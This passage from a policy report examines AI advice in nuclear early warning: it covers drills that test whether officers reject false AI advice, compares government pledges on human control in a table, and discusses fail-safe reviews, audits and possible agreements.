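Testing whether officers reject false advice would take a manageable number of drills. If they rejected it in all of 299 independent drills, testers could be 95 percent confident that officers would accept false advice less than 1 percent of the time under those conditions. Sixty crews could do this with five drills each. A changed model would need new tests, because its errors could be different and a better record could lead officers to check its advice less.

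Those figures would still come from an exercise. The Arms Control Association calls exercises and wargames "crucial, yet insufficient" because no simulation can capture all of nuclear command in a real crisis. A good result would not show that the officers would act safely in an emergency, but a bad one would be a strong reason to keep the system out of the warning center.

For some tasks, the best safeguard may be to withhold AI advice altogether. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) identifies opportunities in planning and predictive maintenance but gives priority to avoiding catastrophic risks and preserving human judgment. A failed prediction about a worn-out part does much less harm than a false report that an attack has begun. However, a center without AI might miss an attack that AI would have recognized. This is a stronger argument for using AI to detect missiles than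 to judge an enemy's intentions, because engineers can measure the benefit only for detection.

### Do the pledges cover advice?

Governments have worded their promises to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons in several ways. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects most of these wordings in a table, along with proposals that governments and legislators have not yet agreed to.

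| Commitment or proposal | Key wording | Status | Covers advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | Human control and involvement for actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on use | Political commitment | Yes, but undefined |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Joint political statement | No |
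| US defense law for 2025, Section 1638 | AI "should not compromise" positive human action in executing presidential decisions | Enacted statement of policy | Not directly |
| UN resolution 80/23, December 2025 | "human control and oversight" over nuclear command systems | Adopted, not binding | Yes, in general terms |
| India, February 2026 | Nuclear decisions "will remain under human control" | Political statement | Unclear |
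| United States, May 2026 | A human in the loop "for informing and executing" the president's decisions | National policy | Yes, but undefined |
| Russia, 2026 | Human judgment plays "a decisive role" in the nuclear field | National report | Unclear |
| US Senate committee bill for 2027 | No AI for a "decision to initiate the launch or detonation" | Draft in mid-2026 | The ban does not |
| Manchester Compact, November 2026 | Humans must "always retain control over AI systems" | British proposal | Not specifically |

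The 2024 statement by Biden and Xi covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The American, British and French wording, which the Trump administration repeated in May 2026, also covers the earlier steps because it includes the word "informing". But the Pentagon's 2012 definition of "in the loop" describes a person who selects and authorizes specific targets, and it sets no standard for a person reading a warning summary. An officer who glanced at the summary and passed it on might count as being in the loop.

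The nuclear states are not preparing a shared standard either. The Arms Control Association reports that they have not agreed on definitions or limits for AI tools in nuclear operations, and were not holding active talks on how to put the principle into practice. Russia objects to some of the likely terms, including "meaningful human control" and "explainability", because international law does not clearly define them. The terms are vague, though Russia's objection may be partly tactical.

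Patriot's history suggests that a vague requirement for human control may change little in practice. A US law of the late 1980s forbade funding for certain missile defenses that could fire without an affirmative human decision. Hawley writes that Patriot and similar systems operated for about twenty years under a comparable requirement for "positive human control", which nobody clearly defined. In his experience, it had little effect on design or operations, and officials would declare it met if the control station had "a warm body" in it.

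Section 1638 of the 2025 defense law uses nearly the same language, "positive human actions". ETO AGORA's summary of the provision, *Servicemember Quality of Life Improvement and National Defense Authorization Act*, adds that AI should not undermine nuclear safeguards or alter how the military validates command communications. These principles are useful, but the section contains no test of whether an officer can judge AI advice. Encode, a campaign group that helped develop the provision, describes it in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* as allowing AI in early warning while people keep the final authorization. On that reading, Congress accepted AI advice and protected only the steps that follow it.

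The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft in June 2026 that would bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee left out a ban on using AI for nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed separately, so AI could still help choose targets for American nuclear weapons.

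The less famous parts of the draft may matter more for advice. They would require military AI systems to give their controllers adequate monitoring data and to record how they selected targets, and would create a repository of failures and near misses. Such a repository could start to fill a gap in the air defense record, where almost nobody counts the errors that crews caught. The rules might not cover a chatbot summary in an intelligence report, because the committee wrote them mainly for weapons and the use of force.

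The draft would also have the Pentagon's test office check these systems in realistic conditions against adaptive enemies. The administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds in the same year. By mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing the version the House passed with the Senate committee's in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, so the final law could differ.

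The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) has the broadest wording. It demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those with AI, not only of the launch decision. It also expresses concern that AI could distort the setting in which leaders decide and leave them less time.

The resolution lists "cognitive and automation biases" among the technical limits of AI, as something that affects training data and the design of algorithms. But automation bias is mainly a problem in the people who use the output, such as the *Gettysburg*'s watch, who did not ask whether IFF was working. A government could read the passage as a request for cleaner data, which would not have made the watch ask.

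The vote showed how little the resolution binds the states it addresses. The United Nations recorded 118 committee votes in favor, nine against and 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea were among the nine. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from the Singapore research school RSIS, notes that every nuclear-armed state opposed the resolution or abstained, but says the forum the resolution created for further discussion is valuable. Britain and France had already promised human involvement in "informing" decisions, so they may have objected to the Assembly demanding it rather than to the idea itself.

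Britain made its own, much wider proposal on November 30, 2026, when Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, to be agreed during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Its four aims are that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers report risks and incidents, that independent experts can check the developers, and that the public can be confident AI is a force for good. The announcement does not mention nuclear weapons.

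The G20 includes six of the nine nuclear-armed states, so the compact could reach governments that rejected or avoided the UN text. Its demand for quick incident reports would suit nuclear warning. But it mostly targets companies developing advanced AI, so a defense ministry that buys a model and uses it in secret would probably fall outside the reporting rules. The idea that people can "step in" when AI goes wrong also depends on their having the skill that Patriot crews lacked.

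Critics make two complaints about these pledges. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) argues that existing efforts fail to address decision-support systems, which can open new paths to escalation without controlling a weapon. War on the Rocks warns that ruling out autonomous launch would hardly reduce the risk of an unintended launch. The pledges still have value because a ban on autonomous launch rules out one very dangerous design, but the critics are right that it leaves AI advice almost untouched.

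### Reviews, audits and agreements

A nuclear state can examine its own systems without waiting for an international agreement. In a fail-safe review, it looks for ways that accidents, false warnings, unauthorized acts or cyberattacks could lead to the use of its weapons, and then fixes the problems it finds. The United States held one in the early 1990s under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, and Congress required another in the defense law for 2022. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, wants all nuclear states to hold such reviews and include AI in them.

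This approach fits the evidence well because people already knew about many of the faults before the earlier accidents. Testers had seen Patriot confuse aircraft with missiles, sailors had seen IFF fail, and NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing. A review with access to secret systems could collect such knowledge and trace how AI outputs from ordinary intelligence work reach the president, though it might find that nobody knows how they do.

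When a state inspects itself, the reviewers may depend on the commands they examine, and outsiders cannot see whether anyone acted on the findings. After 1980, Congress and its auditors helped by publishing enough about the false alarms for outsiders to judge the repairs.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* proposes a common method for weighing such risks. It notes that AI could give leaders more time by processing warning data faster, but also that states may be unable to verify that their rivals keep humans in control. Outside inspectors would find it harder to tell whether an officer questioned an AI summary than to count missile silos.

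The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* recommends that military officials report regularly on their use of AI tools in nuclear operations and that independent auditors check their practices. It also urges states to abandon plans for prompt retaliation. Abandoning those plans would do more than any display to protect a president from bad advice, because radar data, a second opinion or the missing record behind a claim could arrive before the decision. Supporters of prompt retaliation reply that a country that waits could lose its land-based missiles and weaken deterrence. The dispute is much older than AI, but AI advice makes extra time more valuable if its errors are hard to recognize quickly.

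Arms Control Today published two features on the subject in November 2026, the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* and *Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration Into Nuclear Weapons Operations*. *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that "cooperative security agreements must turn a broad political principle into operational safeguards". The emphasis on operations is welcome after years of statements about who makes the decision, but governments that are not yet discussing definitions will be slow to agree.

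States could begin with promises that expose few secrets. Each could declare that it keeps a direct sensor path that AI cannot alter, tests officers with false advice, and labels AI-generated claims in warning reports. Rivals could not verify all of this, but each state would have its own reason to comply, because a leader deceived by a faulty warning endangers their own country too. States could also improve the exchange of launch notices, so that a notice like Norway's in 1995 reaches the radar crew.
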